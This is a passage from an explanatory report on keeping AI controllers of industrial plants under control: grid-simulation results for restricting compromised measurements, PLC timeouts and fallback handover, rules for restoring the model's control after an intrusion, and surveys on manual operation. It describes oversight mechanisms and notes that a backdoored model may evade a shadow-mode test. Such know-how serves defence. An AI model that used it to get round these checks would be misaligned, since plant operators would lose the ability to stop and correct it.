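The first experiment restricted only measurements, over 2,000 runs of 40 steps each. It compared the graduated modes with two alternatives, one with no restrictions and a cruder one that either trusted a measurement point fully or isolated it.

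| Average result | No restrictions | Trust or isolate | Graduated modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised measurement points | 9.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Attacks that passed the check and kept at least 5% of their effect | 69.9% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Measurements still visible | 100% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| Estimation uncertainty (lower is better) | 1.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

Both policies contained the attack well, and the crude one did slightly better on everything except visibility, where the graduated modes kept only half a percentage point more, or about a quarter of one measurement out of 55. The average uncertainty score needs careful interpretation, because the score is set to 100 whenever too few measurements remain to calculate the grid's state, and a few such moments can raise the average a lot.

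The second experiment also restricted the commands sent to generators, over 8,000 decisions at each of three levels of demand. With the restrictions, the grid broke a fixed limit 15, 18 and 23 times as demand rose, but it never did when every generator could follow the same commands in full. At the highest demand, the failures were surpluses of power involving at least one generator in safe-local mode, which in this study meant holding its previous output. This is the blocked pump's problem on a larger scale, though the grid broke the limit in fewer than 0.3% of decisions.

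The Safety Engine did not predict this harm. The restriction term was zero for every response it selected, and a version without the term made identical choices in all 24,000 decisions. The engine may have missed the harm because its predictions used forecast demand, while the failures appeared after the simulation applied the actual demand.

A third experiment added a prediction of the grid's frequency over the next five seconds. This changed 92 of 8,000 decisions. The frequency was steadier in 40 of those cases, less steady in 49 and the same in three. Lotto and colleagues therefore conclude that the study does not establish a consistent improvement in control.

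Delay had a clearer effect, even though the commands themselves were the same. When authorising a full command took 0.4 seconds instead of 0.1, and a restricted one 0.6 instead of 0.2, the average peak frequency deviation rose from 0.028 to 0.042 Hz and the time to settle rose from 0.08 to 0.23 seconds. These deviations are small on a 60 Hz grid, but slower authorisation could matter more in a less stable process. The restriction term does not always reflect this harm, because a delay that affects both the response and the reference cancels out, so a plant needs a separate deadline for decisions.

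The simulation used a simplified grid, one family of attacks, and limits and weights that the researchers chose. A plant could adopt the three permissions and the fixed conditions now, since neither depends on a precise prediction of harm. It would need to test the scoring on a good simulation of its own process before using it.

### Taking over from the model

The plant must also notice when the model falls silent. The time it can wait depends on how fast the process drifts. Suppose that at a fixed motor speed the pressure can rise from 5 bar by up to 0.02 bar a second, and that the fallback controller needs 15 seconds to stop the rise. To stay below 6 bar, the timeout $T$ must satisfy

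$$T < \frac{6-5}{0.02} - 15 = 35\ \text{seconds}$$

A timeout of 25 seconds tolerates one missed command and leaves some margin. The timer should be in the PLC so that it keeps running if the server or gateway fails. Only a command that has passed every check should reset it. If heartbeats or rejected commands could also reset it, the server could keep control indefinitely even if its model had frozen or the gateway was rejecting every command. The model should therefore resend its current setpoint every 10 seconds, even when the setpoint hasn't changed.

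The plant should also limit how long its controller relies on old measurements. In the grid study, the controller could use the last valid estimate for one step if the current one failed its checks. After a second failure in a row, it issued no new commands that depended on an estimate.

When the fallback controller takes over, its first output should match what the motor is already doing. A simple pressure controller might calculate

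$$\text{speed} = 100\,e + I$$

where $e$ is the pressure shortfall in bar and $I$ is a correction that builds up while the pressure is low and shrinks while it is high. Suppose the motor is running at 1,560 RPM and the pressure is 4.9 bar. The first part is then 10 RPM, so the PLC should set $I$ to 1,550 at the moment of handover. If $I$ still held 1,400 from the last time the controller ran, the setpoint would drop by 150 RPM at once, which could send a pressure surge down the pipe.

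Leaving the fallback controller running in the background doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose $I$ grows by 1 RPM a second for each bar of shortfall, and the model holds the pressure 0.1 bar below the fallback controller's target. After an hour, $I$ has grown by 360 RPM, and the motor would speed up suddenly at the handover. The PLC should keep adjusting $I$ to match the setpoint in use. It should take that setpoint from its own memory, since the model's last command may never have passed the gateway.

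If the current speed is dangerous, for example because an intruder has pushed the pressure to 5.8 bar, the PLC should reduce the speed as quickly as the pump and pipe allow rather than aim for a smooth start.

### Letting the model back in

In the Darmstadt heating network, the model resumed control automatically once the buffer tank's temperature was back in its permitted band. That is reasonable when the model has controlled badly, but after a break-in, an automatic return would give the intruder control of the plant again as soon as the tank recovered. Control could also switch repeatedly between the model and the fallback controller, so the PLC might allow one automatic return after a short communication fault and require a person to restore the model's control after a second fault.

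Safety-Aware Zero Trust treats restoration as a new authorisation that may require fresh attestation, functional tests, a minimum waiting time and a return in stages. In the grid study, the threshold for restricting a command connection was a 20% estimated probability of compromise, and the threshold for restoring it was 15%. The gap keeps the connection from switching rapidly between restricted and restored. But a low estimate may only mean that the alerts have stopped, which is weak evidence that an intruder has gone.

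Before the model controls the motor again, the plant could require approval from a shift supervisor and a security engineer, using separate accounts. The supervisor can judge whether the plant is steady, and the engineer can judge whether the server is clean. A key switch at the PLC would be better still, because an intruder on the network cannot turn it. The model's server should have no part in the decision.

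How much evidence staff need before trusting the model again depends on the cause. If a certificate expired, a valid new one and a successful test message may be enough. After an intrusion, staff should find out how the intruder got in, rebuild the server, replace its keys, and check the signatures on the model and its scaling constants. They should also compare the sensors with independent instruments and keep records from the suspect period out of the training data.

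If the model itself misbehaved, the cause may remain unclear. CISA warns that recovery can take longer when a model's decisions are hard to explain, because engineers struggle to diagnose the error. If engineers want to return to an older model, a loader that refuses old versions will reject it, so they would have to retest the model and sign it under a new version number.

Before regaining control, the model can run for a day on live readings while its commands go only to a log. That gives 8,640 proposals to check against the motor's limits and the fallback controller's choices. Some proposals will differ from the fallback's choices because a useful model sometimes does better. A hidden backdoor may not show up in this test. The plant may also have changed during a long outage, such as through a pump replacement, and CISA notes that such changes can make a model less accurate.

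Returning control to the model needs the same matching as the handover. If the motor is at 1,480 RPM and the model's software still has 1,560 in memory, the first command may exceed the step limit. The software should read the current setpoint first, and the gateway could restrict the model to 1,450 to 1,510 RPM for the first few hours.

### Could people run the plant by hand?

If the fallback controller fails too, the plant depends on its operators. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, calls for more attention to resilience in US policy on AI security. According to The IT Nerd, the paper cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

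The figure comes from the *State of ICS/OT Security Survey* of 696 practitioners, which SANS (2026), a cybersecurity training company, released a week earlier. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) describes the question more precisely as whether critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control systems, for more than 48 hours. Besides the 15% who said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know.

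These answers are respondents' opinions of their own plants, and so many answered "don't know" that the true figure is uncertain. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, adds that seven vendors sponsored the survey and that several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. The question also covers a worse situation than losing a model, since a plant that disconnects its model but keeps its PLCs and operator screens should find it much easier to keep running.

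A 48-hour test is also short compared with some real outages. According to Hinton, 31% of the ransomware incidents in the survey put a facility or system out of action for eight to 30 days, and 11% for one to three months. Hoffman, citing the 2025 SANS survey, reports that almost a fifth of industrial incidents took more than a month to remedy.

Executives were more confident in a separate SANS survey. All who answered expected production to continue if their office network were fully compromised, including 62% who expected to rely on manual controls for a time. As Hinton points out, the two surveys asked different questions, and SANS does not say how many executives took part, so the size of the gap means little. Plants' actual practice is more informative. Only 29% of respondents test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. Zorz reports that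 83% of the executives' incident exercises require the office IT security team to attend, but only 58% require plant managers and the engineers and operators who would have to run the process.

An earlier SANS survey, from 2023, found that 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for reduced or manual operation. Planning for reduced operation is easier than sustaining full manual production for two days, so the surveys don't show that plants have become less prepared.

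A model that works well may leave operators less able to run the plant without it. CISA and its partner agencies warn that operators who rely too much on AI can lose the skills to run equipment safely by hand, and can miss safety-critical information that the AI has missed. Running the ENEOS column by hand for 48 hours would take about 192 rounds of valve adjustments. After years of model control, newer staff may never have made these adjustments on the real column.

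A plant may also rely on the knowledge of very few people. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk.

Regular practice is the obvious remedy. The motor could run on its fallback controller for one shift a month and under manual control for an hour of that shift, with a different operator each time. Where the model is more efficient than people, as at ENEOS, practice reduces efficiency, so a plant might schedule it for periods of low production. Some practice shifts should still be at full load, because controlling a pump by hand at 3 a.m. with few users connected is little evidence that an operator can do so at the morning peak.
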